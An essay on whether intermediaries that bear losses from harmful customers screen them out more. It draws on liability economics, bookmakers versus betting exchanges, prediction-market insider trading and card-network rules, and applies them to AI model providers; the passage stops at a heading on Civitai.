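# Does bearing risk make AI intermediaries screen out harmful use?

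## Why an intermediary that bears losses might screen more

An intermediary is a company that stands between a supplier or customer and the people affected by what that supplier or customer does. For example, a bank moves a payment from a shopper to a shop, an app store delivers a developer's program to a phone, and an AI company lets other firms' software send questions to its language model. Some customers do harm by running scams or selling dangerous goods. An intermediary can try to stop them by screening, which includes checking who customers are, watching how they use the service, restricting them or turning them away.

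Screening costs money and loses fees, so a company needs a reason to do it. One possible reason is that the company bears part of the loss when a customer does harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim about AI systems, saying that who invests in preventing a bad outcome depends on who bears the loss from it. If that is right, a company that collects its fee whatever happens will screen less than one that shares the losses, and moving losses onto AI companies would make them more careful about whom they serve. The idea is older than modern AI, and betting is an unusually clear example of it.

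### One bet, two kinds of company

*What is a betting exchange?* (2019) gives the example of a football match between Liverpool and Tottenham, for which the bookmaker William Hill offered odds of 1.55 on Liverpool. At those odds, a customer who stakes $10 gets back $15.50 if Liverpool win. The bookmaker is the other party to the bet, so it keeps the $10 if Liverpool do not win and loses $5.50 if they do.

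A betting exchange, such as Betfair, matches a customer who wants to back Liverpool with another who wants to bet against them. At the same odds, the opponent, not the exchange, stands to win $10 or lose $5.50. The exchange takes a commission. If it charges 2% of the winner's profit, it collects 11 cents when Liverpool win and 20 cents when they don't.

Now suppose the customer is very skilled and has correctly worked out that Liverpool's chance is 70%, when odds of 1.55 imply about 65%. The bookmaker can then expect to lose 85 cents on the bet (a 70% chance of losing $5.50, less a 30% chance of gaining $10), so it has a reason to limit this customer or refuse the bet. The exchange still expects to earn its few cents, because the opponent bears the expected loss.

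The bookmaker is a loss-bearing intermediary, one that pays some of the cost when a transaction it allowed goes wrong. The exchange is a fee-only intermediary, which earns a fee or commission and pays nothing when a transaction causes harm. British law uses "intermediary" more narrowly. Under the official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005*, a "betting intermediary" provides a service for others to make or accept bets and takes no part in the bet itself, so the term covers exchanges but not bookmakers.

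A company can hold a betting licence without carrying the risk on the bets it accepts. Some British operators immediately passed every bet on to a third party, apparently because a betting licence also let them put gaming machines on the premises. According to the Gambling Commission's *Is the operator offering betting or acting as a betting intermediary?*, the regulator considers whether an operator makes profits and losses on the betting or earns commission on volume. It also considers whether somebody else has agreed to protect the operator from loss, for example through an indemnity (a contractual promise to cover another party's losses). The same questions are worth asking of any company that appears to carry a risk.

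Betting is an imperfect guide because the customers who cost a bookmaker money are skilled bettors, who do not harm the public. Losses give a company a reason to screen out customers who are expensive to it. The public benefits only where a law, a contract or an industry rule makes the company pay for harm to the public.

Most AI services bear little or none of the loss from harmful use. A model API, for example, is a paid connection through which other companies' software sends requests to an AI model. Its provider earns the same from a fraudster's requests as from a travel agent's, and if the fraudster cheats somebody, the victim bears the loss unless a court, a statute or a contract moves it to the provider. Cloud hosts, which rent out servers, are fee-only by default in the same way, meaning they collect fees without bearing the losses. So are app stores, which take a cut of sales (15–30%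 of in-app transactions in Apple's case, according to Lefouili and Madio's 2022 paper *The economics of platform liability*). Any of these companies can become loss-bearing for one kind of harm and not others. An AI provider that promises to pay its customers' copyright losses is loss-bearing for copyright but may still be fee-only for fraud.

### Making a third party pay

The law can make harmful customers pay for the damage they do, but it can also hold intermediaries liable. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither committed misconduct nor mainly benefited from it, but who might have been able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. He used the term gatekeeper liability for cases where the third party can disrupt the misconduct by refusing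 to cooperate. An API provider fits this description because it can close an account, and a cloud host does because it can switch off a server.

The main argument for making someone other than the wrongdoer liable is that the wrongdoer often can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect their choices. In Shavell's model, a person with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability (the rule that whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were), and above that level care rises with wealth. Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim, so they are often better off without it. The extreme case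 is a scammer whose company has no assets or whom no court can reach.

Two further points in Shavell apply to intermediaries. First, an intermediary can be judgment-proof too. A small start-up that serves a model to thousands of customers may have far too little money to pay for the harm they do with it, and making the start-up liable would then achieve little. Second, insurance will weaken a large intermediary's incentive to take precautions unless the insurer can observe those precautions, in which case it will tie the premium to them.

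Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, is wary of holding gatekeepers liable. He notes that they may put more work into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and that they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch. He thinks such liability makes sense only where, combined with direct liability for the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish.

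The fees matter more when the intermediary needs the client more than the client needs the intermediary. An auditor who refuses to sign off on a client's accounts can lose that client to another auditor. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) contrasts this with large firms that control access to a market, which can impose a devastating sanction by ending a relationship. AI providers seem to fall between the two. Like auditors, they depend on their customers' fees. They also control something their customers need, but a customer who loses one model can usually find another.

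### Hua and Spier's model

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out how much liability it takes to change a company's behaviour, which nothing above addresses. Hua and Spier had Facebook and Amazon in mind. In the case of a model API, the "platform" is the AI provider and the "firms" are its business customers.

A platform connects firms with users, charging each firm a fee *p* per interaction and users nothing. Some firms are harmful and some are safe, and only the firm knows which it is. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction (a fraudulent advertisement can be very profitable), but they are also more likely to cause harm. The expected harm exceeds their gain, so people as a whole would be better off without them.

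The platform can audit firms to find harmful ones. Its audit effort, *e*, is the chance that it catches any given harmful firm. The first bit of effort is almost free, each further bit costs more, and catching every harmful firm is prohibitively expensive. The platform first announces its fee and audit effort, and firms decide whether to join. It then audits those that join and blocks the harmful ones it finds. The remaining firms deal with users, and users who are harmed sue.

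If harmful firms can't pay damages, the platform can't keep them out by charging more. Harmful firms gain more than safe ones and would pay more to get in, so a higher fee drives out the safe firms first. The platform does best by charging exactly what a safe firm is willing to pay. Harmful firms will join at that fee too, so the platform can only keep them out by auditing.

Let *m* be the share of firms that are harmful, *q* the chance that a harmful firm causes harm, *r* the much smaller chance for a safe one, *L* the amount the platform must pay for each harm, and *c*(*e*) the cost of auditing. The platform's profit per firm is

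profit = *m*(1 − *e*)(*p* − *qL*) + (1 − *m*)(*p* − *rL*) − *c*(*e*)

Everything turns on *p* − *qL*, which is what a harmful firm is worth to the platform: its fee less the platform's expected payout. With no liability, *L* is zero and a harmful firm is worth its full fee. Auditing would mean spending money in order to lose revenue, so the platform does none. It starts to audit only when the expected payout is larger than the fee. From there it adds effort until the cost of a little more, *c*′(*e*), equals what that effort saves:

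*m*(*qL* − *p*) = *c*′(*e*)

A planner who cared about everybody equally would use a similar rule, with the full harm *D* in place of *L* and the harmful firm's benefit *B* in place of the fee: *m*(*qD* − *B*) = *c*′(*e*). The platform ignores any harm it doesn't pay for, which pushes it to audit less than the planner would. It also ignores whatever the harmful firm gains beyond the fee, which pushes it to audit more.

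### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. Each harm costs the victim 1,000. A harmful customer has a 5% chance of causing one and a safe customer a 0.1% chance. Harmful customers gain 30 from the service and safe ones gain 20, so the fee is 20. A tenth of customers are harmful, and none of them can pay damages. The marginal cost of auditing is 2*e*/(1 − *e*).

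A harmful customer causes 50 of expected harm for a gain of 30, a net loss to society of 20. With a tenth of customers harmful, the planner's rule is 0.1 × 20 = 2*e*/(1 − *e*), which gives *e* = 0.5. It is worth catching half of the harmful customers and no more. The platform's own choice depends on its liability:

| Platform's liability per harm | Expected payout per harmful customer | Fee minus payout | Harmful customers it blocks |
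| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 600 | 30 | −10 | 33% |
| 800 | 40 | −20 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50 | −30 | 60% |

The first 400 of liability has no effect on screening. A lawmaker who raised the platform's share of losses from zero to 300 would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that liability doesn't work. Above 400, screening increases quickly. It reaches the efficient level at 800 and exceeds it at 1,000, because the platform then counts a harmful customer as a loss of 30 (a payout of 50 minus a fee of 20), while the loss to society is only 20.

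I would not make too much of the overshoot, which is cheap with these numbers.

Compared with no screening, blocking half of the harmful customers raises total value by about 0.61 per customer, and blocking 60% reduces that gain by only about 0.05. The main model assumes that audits never wrongly block a safe customer. When Hua and Spier allow for such mistakes, the platform has even less reason to audit, because it loses a fee for each customer it wrongly blocks, and the best level of liability stays the same or rises.

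A more serious problem is that victims can't always tell which company was involved. Suppose they can trace only 30% of harms to the platform. Under full liability of 1,000, the platform's expected payout per harmful customer is then 15, less than the fee of 20, so it stops screening. Victims have to trace more than 40% of harms before the platform audits anyone. A court could restore efficient screening by awarding more than the harm itself, about 2,670 per successful claim if 30% of harms are traced. This problem seems especially relevant to AI, since the victim of a scam email will usually have no idea whether a model wrote it, or which one.

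A platform's incentive to screen depends on the fee it collects as well as the damages it pays. Hua and Spier assume that the platform can't charge more to a customer it has identified as harmful, and note that it would have more reason to keep that customer if it could. In the example, a platform that could charge such customers their full 30 would keep them until its liability passed 600.

Finally, the result depends on harmful customers being unable to pay damages. It would change if courts could collect even a small amount from them, about 245 per harm, because they would then value the service less than safe customers do. Even with no liability of its own, the platform would set a fee of about 19.75, which only safe customers would pay.

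### When others already have a reason to be careful

In the model so far, users have no say in whom they deal with. Hua and Spier also consider a shop-like platform, where users can refuse to buy. Danger then lowers what users will pay, which lowers what sellers will pay the platform, so the platform loses money from harmful sellers even without lawsuits. If users can see how much the platform audits and take all of the harm into account, platform liability is unnecessary and can make matters worse. If they can't see the auditing, liability still helps, even when users are perfectly careful. If the harm falls on outsiders, the users' caution doesn't protect the victims, and the original result holds again. Much AI misuse resembles this last case, because the target of a fraud or a fake image never agreed to deal with the AI provider's customer.

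Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI supply chain directly and is more sceptical of liability. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms add their own safety work before competing for consumers. When something goes wrong, the firms bear the cost. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

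The provider in this model earns only fees, but it still invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little, since part of the gain goes to others. In Tsoy's extension, making the provider liable changes little, because the provider can recover its liability costs through higher fees and leave its safety investment unchanged.

The two models conflict less than they appear to. In Tsoy's model, firms want to avoid accidents, bear the costs when accidents happen, and can bargain over who pays. Under those conditions, it hardly matters who the law initially makes bear the loss. Hua and Spier likewise find that platform liability is unnecessary when firms can pay in full. They support liability where customers profit from the harm and will never pay for it. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic ones. The case for making AI providers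 pay is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse by people who can't be made to pay than for mistakes by established companies.

### Screening without liability

Companies that only collect fees also screen. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple dropped the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, although no court had ordered any of them to pay for what Parler's users did.

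Lefouili and Madio discuss several reasons a platform might screen. The simplest is that a marketplace that expects its buyers to come back has a reason to remove fakes that would disappoint them. A video site aimed at families will moderate its content to keep advertisers, who don't want their brands next to abuse. Hate speech by a small minority can drive away a much larger number of ordinary users. A platform may also screen to control competition among its sellers, which has little to do with safety. Less directly, it may screen to protect its general reputation and in the hope of heading off stricter regulation.

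Regulators already require some companies to police their business partners. Van Loo describes how American agencies have required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards and American Express to monitor independent debt collectors for deceptive practices. A company under such an order faces penalties if it fails to monitor its partners, whether or not anyone can prove a particular harm. These penalties differ from sharing the victim's loss, but they can lead an otherwise fee-only company to screen.

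All of these reasons have limits, most of which depend on who is harmed. Lefouili and Madio use the example of an imitation branded shoe. The buyer knows it is a fake and is happy with the price, the platform earns its commission, and only the brand owner loses. The platform may protect a brand owner that sells a lot through it, but otherwise removing the fakes just loses the platform money. Users' threats to leave are also weaker when one platform dominates or when users would have to persuade all their friends to move too. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that American courts and lawmakers were wrong to assume market incentives would be enough, because many of the harms fall on people outside the platform's network and platforms can earn money from the activity that causes them.

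In the numerical example, these pressures have the same effect as a payout. If every harmful customer drove away other business worth 25, the platform would block 20% of them even with no liability, because 25 is more than the fee of 20. This makes real evidence hard to interpret, since a company that screens hard may be doing so to protect its reputation, whether it bears losses or only collects fees.

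Some kinds of liability can reduce screening. If a company is liable only for harmful use it knew about, screening can make it liable by revealing that use. Lefouili and Madio report that the European rules that preceded the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, drew this criticism because they lacked a clause protecting companies that removed objectionable material voluntarily and in good faith.

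### What a real case has to show

The idea holds in a given industry only if the intermediary actually pays when a customer does harm. It must owe money, victims or business partners must be able to collect it, and no insurer or indemnity can have taken over the liability. The payment must also be large relative to the revenue from that customer. A provider that earns millions from a customer and faces an occasional small claim is in practice fee-only, whatever its contract terms.

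The best evidence is a change over time. If a ruling or a new contract moves one kind of loss onto an intermediary, it may tighten its checks for that harm but not for the harms it still doesn't pay for. Reputation would not easily explain this, because a company worried about its name would care about the other harms too. If the checks tighten for every harm, a scandal, a regulator or better detection software is a more likely cause. Comparing two companies at one moment is weaker evidence, since a bookmaker and an exchange differ in many ways besides who pays the winners.

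It also matters whom the screening catches. A company can protect itself by dropping every customer in a risky line of business, or every customer too small to be worth checking, but neither policy shows that it has become better at finding the harmful ones. An intermediary that has to pay for harm might also simply raise its fees and keep the same customers. In that industry, bearing losses would not have led to more screening.

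## Bookmakers, betting exchanges and whom each turns away

If bearing losses makes a company screen, bookmakers should turn away skilled bettors and exchanges should have no reason to. British bookmakers do turn many of them away. In early 2025 the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, asked some of the largest online operators how often they restricted customers for commercial reasons, rather than to protect gamblers or stop money laundering. The Commission's chief executive reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) that these companies had 14,923,840 active accounts, meaning accounts that placed at least one bet in 2024, and had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%.

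### Whom bookmakers restrict

The usual method is to lower the most a customer may stake. Operators did this to 62% of the restricted accounts. They closed 52%, often after first cutting the stakes, and left 19% open with a maximum stake of zero. Rhodes also gives the size of the cuts for customers who could still bet:

| Largest stake allowed, as a share of the normal maximum | Share of stake-limited accounts |
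| --- | --- |
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.04% |
| 50–89% | 7.50% |
| 10–49% | 29.43% |
| 1–9% | 36.22% |
| Above zero, up to 1% | 22.41% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some operators counted accounts twice. Most of these customers could stake less than a tenth of the normal amount, and more than a fifth could bet at most £5 where others could bet £500.

Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Combined with the totals, these figures imply that operators restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones. These rates are approximate because two operators had trouble supplying the profit figures.

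So winners were more than twice as likely to face a restriction, but over nine in ten of them faced none, and half of the restricted accounts were losing. This is probably because past profit is a poor guide to skill. Most people who are ahead after a few bets have been lucky, and a skilled bettor can be behind after a bad run. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, by Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, describes bookmakers as watching how customers bet and restricting those who look well informed. The Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that 31.8% of readers surveyed said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. Racing Post readers probably bet more seriously than the average account holder, and many people hold several accounts, so the survey and the Commission's 4.31% can both be right.

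Bookmakers are free to turn away successful bettors. Rhodes points out that bookmakers have no duty to serve everyone and that discrimination law does not protect these bettors.

### The customer who loses

A bookmaker keeps what its customers lose, so someone gambling away more than they can afford is a very profitable customer. Grant and colleagues quote a 2016 Guardian report about a woman who opened an account with Bet365, deposited £30,000 and lost £23,000 on horse races in a day. Bet365 emailed her the same day to say it had raised her maximum bet. The next day she bet her remaining £7,000 and won, taking her balance to about £54,000. Bet365 then cut her maximum stake on racing to £1, but told her she could still gamble as much as she liked on its gaming products, where it has a guaranteed margin.

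This is a single case, and the newspaper's source was a customer who was taking legal action against the company. But it fits the pattern the loss-bearing idea predicts, within one company and over two days. Bet365 restricted her only where it could lose money to her, and when she had just lost £23,000, it raised her limit instead of checking whether she could afford it.

Neglecting customers who lose heavily doesn't cost a bookmaker money on the bets themselves, so the reason to protect them has to come from elsewhere. In Britain, much of it comes from the regulator, which can make such neglect expensive. In March 2023 the Gambling Commission announced that three William Hill businesses would pay £19.2 million for a series of failures, including letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

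When bookmakers screen for skill they are protecting themselves, much as AI providers do when they bar customers who copy their models.

### Bookmakers that keep their winners

Some bookmakers welcome skilled customers. Pinnacle, an online bookmaker, promises in its "Winners Welcome" policy not to limit successful players or close their accounts. It says it wants betting volume from any customer, and that skilled bettors help it set accurate odds.

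Grant and colleagues explain how this can be profitable. They call companies such as Ladbrokes and William Hill "position-takers", which seldom change their odds and accept heavy losses on some results and gains on others. "Book-balancers", such as Pinnacle and the Asian bookmaker SBOBet, keep moving their odds to attract bets that offset those they have already taken, so their profit depends less on the result. Across 2,132 football matches, SBOBet changed its odds an average of 5.4 times per match in the 24 hours before kick-off, and Ladbrokes 0.8 times.

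In the Liverpool example, the skilled customer's bet cost the bookmaker an expected 85 cents but gave it a better estimate of Liverpool's chances. If the bookmaker responds by shortening the odds from 1.55 to 1.40, the next $10 bet on Liverpool earns it an expected 20 cents, however skilled the customer. A position-taker that leaves the odds at 1.55 has to turn the customer away instead.

Many position-takers do leave such odds up. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work by Franck and others, which found that in 19.2% of 12,782 football matches, a bettor could have locked in a profit by backing an outcome with a bookmaker and betting against it on Betfair, almost entirely at the bookmaker's expense. Generous odds attract ordinary customers, and the bookmaker can afford to offer them because it can refuse people who would bet on almost nothing else.

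Pinnacle still owes the money when its customers win, so carrying the risk on a bet doesn't force a bookmaker to exclude good bettors. But Pinnacle is only a partial counterexample to the idea that bearing risk leads to screening. It says it takes no positions, so it has less at stake on each match than Ladbrokes does, and the idea would predict that it screens less. Its method also works only because accurate odds remove a skilled bettor's advantage. A higher fee does not do the same for fraud, since harmful customers in Hua and Spier's model are willing to pay more than safe ones.

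Betfair could even earn extra from winners. When Grant and colleagues wrote, it could take up to 60% of a winning customer's profits.

### How exchanges came to check their customers

Exchanges brought a new kind of harmful customer. Before they opened, only bookmakers could profit from a horse losing. On an exchange, anybody can "lay" a horse, or bet that it will lose. Fixing a race for a particular horse to win requires help from its rivals, but one jockey can make a horse lose. *Have Betting Exchanges Corrupted Horse Racing?* (Brown and Yang, 2015) gives several examples, including a conspiracy in 2010–11 to lose nine races and profit by laying the horses. The people who took the other side of those bets bore the losses, and the exchange bore none.

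On race-fixing, a bookmaker's interests are closer to the public's than a betting exchange's are, because a bookmaker that takes a fixer's bet loses its own money. But it can protect itself by refusing the bet, which doesn't stop the race from being fixed.

One might have expected a fee-only exchange to do little about fixing in its early years. Hey's *The Big Question* (2008) says that the exchanges at first underestimated what would happen when people could make money from losing horses. Some of their executives had begun to worry by the time the BBC secretly filmed trainers talking about betting against their own horses. The high-street bookmakers, who were losing business to the exchanges, became their main critics. Racing authorities, the police and the government came under pressure to close the exchanges if they did not clean up.

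The exchanges then began checking every customer's registration thoroughly and keeping audit trails. They also had to report suspicious betting, for example when the odds on a horse expected to do well lengthened for no apparent reason. Tennis authorities later made similar arrangements with the exchanges.

Nobody had made the exchanges repay the bettors whom fixers cheated, but the exchanges risked losing their whole business, which is a much stronger reason to act than a share of the losses on a few races. They also had a commercial reason, since people who think a race is fixed won't bet on it. Hey's short account can't show how much each reason mattered, or how much the exchanges would have done if their competitors had kept quiet.

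### Did the exchanges corrupt racing?

Brown and Yang looked for the effects of fixing in Betfair's odds. In their model, a trader offers odds to all comers, some of whom secretly know the result. The rest bet at random. The trader can't tell them apart, so each bet against a horse is a small warning that it might lose. Let *w* be the horse's true chance of winning and *f* the share of bettors who know when it is going to lose. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the trader who receives a bet against the horse should revise its chance to

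*w*(1 − *f*) / (1 + *f*(1 − 2*w*))

If a horse wins half of the time and nobody has inside knowledge, the formula gives 50%. If a fifth of bettors have inside knowledge, it gives 40%, and the trader will set odds to match. Ordinary people who bet against the horse then get a bad price, which is how the trader recovers what the fixers take. If fixing is widespread, horses should therefore win more often than the odds on lay bets imply. The gap between odds and results should also be larger for lay bets than for bets on a horse to win, because it is easier to arrange a loss than a win.

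Brown and Yang tested this on 9,560 British races run between March 2013 and March 2014, using every bet placed on Betfair in the 20 minutes before each race, more than 60 million trades. They found no such gap. Horses won about as often as the odds implied, whichever way people had bet. The estimated distortion was 0.02 percentage points for lay bets and 0.18 for bets to win, and neither was statistically significant. They found the same where fixing seemed most likely: in races with little betting, among horses with unusually heavy laying, and in large fields, where arranging a winner is hardest.

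This is good evidence that fixing was not pervasive, but the test could have missed a lot of it. Brown and Yang give the example of one race in ten having a single dishonest runner in a field of ten. That would mean about 950 fixed races in their sample, but only one bet in a hundred would be affected, too few to show up clearly in the odds. The test also depends on the traders who offer odds having a good idea of how much fixing goes on.

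Brown and Yang measured an exchange a decade after the early scandals, when Betfair and the racing authority already had their audit trail in place. They accept that exchanges might have done serious damage without it. Their result therefore can't show what a fee-only exchange would do without supervision, which is the most important caveat for the comparison with bookmakers.

### Money laundering

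Criminals can also use exchanges to move money. Two people working together can take opposite sides of a bet, and the loser's money arrives in the winner's account looking like gambling winnings. In *The 2026 money laundering and terrorist financing risks*, published in July 2026, the Gambling Commission gave peer-to-peer betting a score of 9 for this risk, the highest possible (3 for likelihood times 3 for impact).

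That score is a regulator's judgement of the risk and is not based on a count of cases, so it does not show that exchanges screen worse than bookmakers. The Commission also rates online betting as a whole as high risk, and it gives the same score of 9 to weak identity checks, forged documents and accounts in other people's names.

Bookmakers, like fee-only exchanges, have little reason of their own to stop laundering. A launderer who bets at safe odds and withdraws most of the money costs a bookmaker nothing and may earn it a small margin. The Commission also gives a 9 to operators whose laundering checks begin mainly when a customer has lost a certain amount, and a careful launderer will not lose much.

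Screening out skilled bettors may make this worse. A bettor whom a bookmaker has restricted can keep betting by opening extra accounts, and Rhodes warns that this undermines the controls meant to prevent crime and detect threats to sport. In 2026 the Commission added poor control of linked and duplicate accounts to its list of risks, again with a score of 9.

### Prediction markets in the United States

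American prediction markets have recently faced a version of Betfair's problem. On Kalshi, the largest, customers trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The contracts are generally fully collateralised (traders put up in advance everything they could lose), so the exchange isn't exposed even to a customer who can't pay. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) puts US trading in October 2026 at $120.7 billion, including $98.2 billion on Kalshi.

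In February 2026 Kalshi announced penalties in two insider-trading cases. In one, an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast bet on markets about the channel and made more than $5,000 (Roberts, 2026). Kalshi concluded that he probably had confidential information and froze his account before he could withdraw any profit. It fined him $20,000, suspended him for two years and reported him to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges (GBH, 2026). In the other case, a former candidate for governor of California traded on his own election.

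A fine of four times the profit deters insiders only if the exchange catches enough of them. Leaving aside suspension and prosecution, someone who would make $5,000 if undetected and lose $20,000 if caught comes out ahead on average if the chance of detection is below one in five. Kalshi's head of enforcement said that it had opened 200 investigations in the past year and that over a dozen had become active cases, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Names Insider Trading Violators Linked to MrBeast, Election Markets*. Nobody can say whether that is enough without knowing how many insiders went unnoticed.

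Kalshi brought these cases without an order from the CFTC, but it had a legal duty to police its customers. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, all CFTC-regulated exchanges have this duty, but none had publicly acted on it against manipulation of an event contract before these two cases. By then the industry was large and closely scrutinized, so it is hard to call the enforcement voluntary.

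Some exchanges ban a wider range of insider trading than the authorities may be able to prosecute, according to Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, trading on confidential information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A fee-only exchange can have good reasons to go further than the law requires. Traders who suspect they are losing to insiders may leave, and the exchanges need the goodwill of the CFTC, which according to Gayed was suing three states to defend federal authority over these markets.

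Neither reason applies as strongly to money laundering, which doesn't cheat the other traders. In *Navigating regulatory uncertainty in the multi-billion-dollar prediction market*, Butler (2026) argued in May that many prediction markets had weaker controls on money laundering than casinos and sportsbooks because they claimed to be financial markets. Her main source was a consultant whose firm works for large gambling operators. Those operators compete with prediction markets, much as high-street bookmakers competed with Betfair, so the claim calls for some caution, though it may still be right.

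On 23 November 2026, the CFTC approved a rule requiring exchanges to collect each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. Exchanges must also record anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10% financial interest in it, and send the CFTC the details in daily files. When the CFTC proposed these requirements, it called the information particularly important for detecting insider trading, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. An exchange that knows a customer works for MrBeast can look more closely when that customer bets on MrBeast's videos. Insiders can still lie about their jobs or ask a friend to place the bet, although the question about financial interests makes using a friend riskier.

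The first parts of the new reporting system take effect on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Exchanges have 12 months from the rule's publication to start filing the identity data. These requirements mean an exchange must know more about its customers, but a trader who loses to an insider still bears the loss.

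## Card networks and the sites they cut off

Someone who pays by card for goods that never arrive can usually get the money back, unlike a trader who loses to an insider on Kalshi. Visa and Mastercard require this in their contracts with banks, but they rarely pay the refunds themselves. The networks are close to fee-only intermediaries, but their rules make other companies bear losses, and those companies do most of the screening.

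### Who pays for a disputed purchase

Suppose a customer pays an online shop $100 for a coat. The bank that issued the customer's card, called the issuer, sends the money through the card network to another bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer connects the shop to the network and is responsible to the network for the shop. A processor such as Stripe often sits between the shop and the acquirer. The shop receives $100 less a fee. Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Mastercard fend off fee foes*, divides this fee into interchange for the issuer, an assessment for the network and a markup for the acquirer or processor. For illustration, say the issuer gets $1.80, the network 20 cents and the acquirer 50 cents.

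The coat never arrives, and the customer complains. The issuer refunds the $100 and takes it back from the acquirer, a reversal known as a chargeback. The acquirer then takes it from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery receipt. If the shop loses the dispute, it bears the loss. But if its owners have disappeared with the money, the acquirer loses $100, as much as it earns on 200 successful sales. The network would lose money only if the acquirer failed as well. Payments with stolen cards mostly work the same way, except that the issuer generally bears the loss if the shop had the buyer confirm the payment with the bank.

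An acquirer therefore bears losses when its merchant is judgment-proof, which is the situation where the case for liability is strongest in Hua and Spier's model. This gives the acquirer a reason to check a new shop's finances, hold back part of its takings and turn away businesses that collect money months before they deliver.

Chargebacks give it no such reason to worry about people outside the transaction. Someone who buys a fake nude image of a classmate gets what they paid for and won't dispute the charge, and the classmate can't dispute it because they didn't pay.

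### The networks' fines

Visa adds fines to these losses through its Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. Each month it adds the number of online payments that banks report as fraudulent to the number that cardholders dispute, and divides the total by the number of completed payments. One payment with a stolen card can count twice, as a fraud report and as a dispute. Visa (2025) sets limits on this ratio both for an acquirer's merchants taken together and for each merchant. The charges below come from PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide*:

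| Who is over the limit | Ratio | Charge per fraud report or dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

In most regions, the limits apply only once reports and disputes reach about 1,500 a month. The merchant limit was 2.2% in most regions until April 2026. Visa also allows a grace period for a first breach in any 12 months, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com.

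The acquirer's limit is much stricter than the merchant's. Suppose an acquirer's ordinary merchants have a ratio of 0.2% and its riskier ones 1.4%. Each risky merchant is within its own limit, but once they account for a quarter of the acquirer's payments, the acquirer reaches 0.5% and starts to incur charges. It can pass these on to merchants. PayPal, for example, warns that once it is over the limit, any merchant at 0.5% or more will pay. A shop with a ratio of 0.8% therefore pays nothing if its acquirer is careful enough to stay below 0.5%, but $8 a case if it isn't.

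A merchant can lower its dispute ratio without becoming more honest. Visa doesn't count disputes that the merchant settles before they become formal, so a dishonest shop can refund only the customers who complain.

Mastercard's rules also cover harm that no cardholder reports. Mastercard (2026) requires acquirers, in the June edition of its rulebook, to verify that each merchant is a genuine business, and it provides for fines when merchants break the rules. Acquirers must also keep out transactions that are illegal or "brand-damaging", according to LegitScript's *BRAM and VIRP Basics* (2023), which puts Mastercard's fines "well into the six figures per transaction". LegitScript sells monitoring services to acquirers, so it has an interest in making the fines sound large. LegitScript also says that a network can ban an acquirer from serving any type of high-risk merchant, which could cost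 far more than a fine.

Here too, the acquirer can pass the fine on to the merchant. As LegitScript explains elsewhere, an acquirer that drops a merchant for such a violation also adds the merchant to a shared database, where it stays for five years. Other acquirers will then be reluctant to take it.

Mastercard tightened its rules on scams in 2026. Acquirers must now scan a new merchant's website before the merchant can take payments, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* Corepay's *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026* reports that since 24 July acquirers have also had 72 hours to investigate signs of a scam, and that they must immediately cut off any merchant they find to be running one. The rules directly require screening, whether or not the acquirer expects to lose money.

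Although Mastercard depends on fees, it has reasons to remove risky merchants. Card issuers are also its customers, and disputes take up their time and money. People will also use their cards less if they expect to be cheated. But Mastercard has some reason to keep risky merchants too. In 2026 it introduced new charges for merchants it classes as high-risk, including adult sites. These merchants pay $1,000 a year, plus two cents and 0.1% of the value of each payment, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*. The per-payment charges on a $20 purchase come to four cents. In Hua and Spier's model, an intermediary has less reason to remove high-risk customers if it can charge them more.

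### Civitai

In 2020, Visa and Mastercard showed their power over a website when they stopped serving Pornhub over allegations about videos on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos and tightened its checks, according to Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026).

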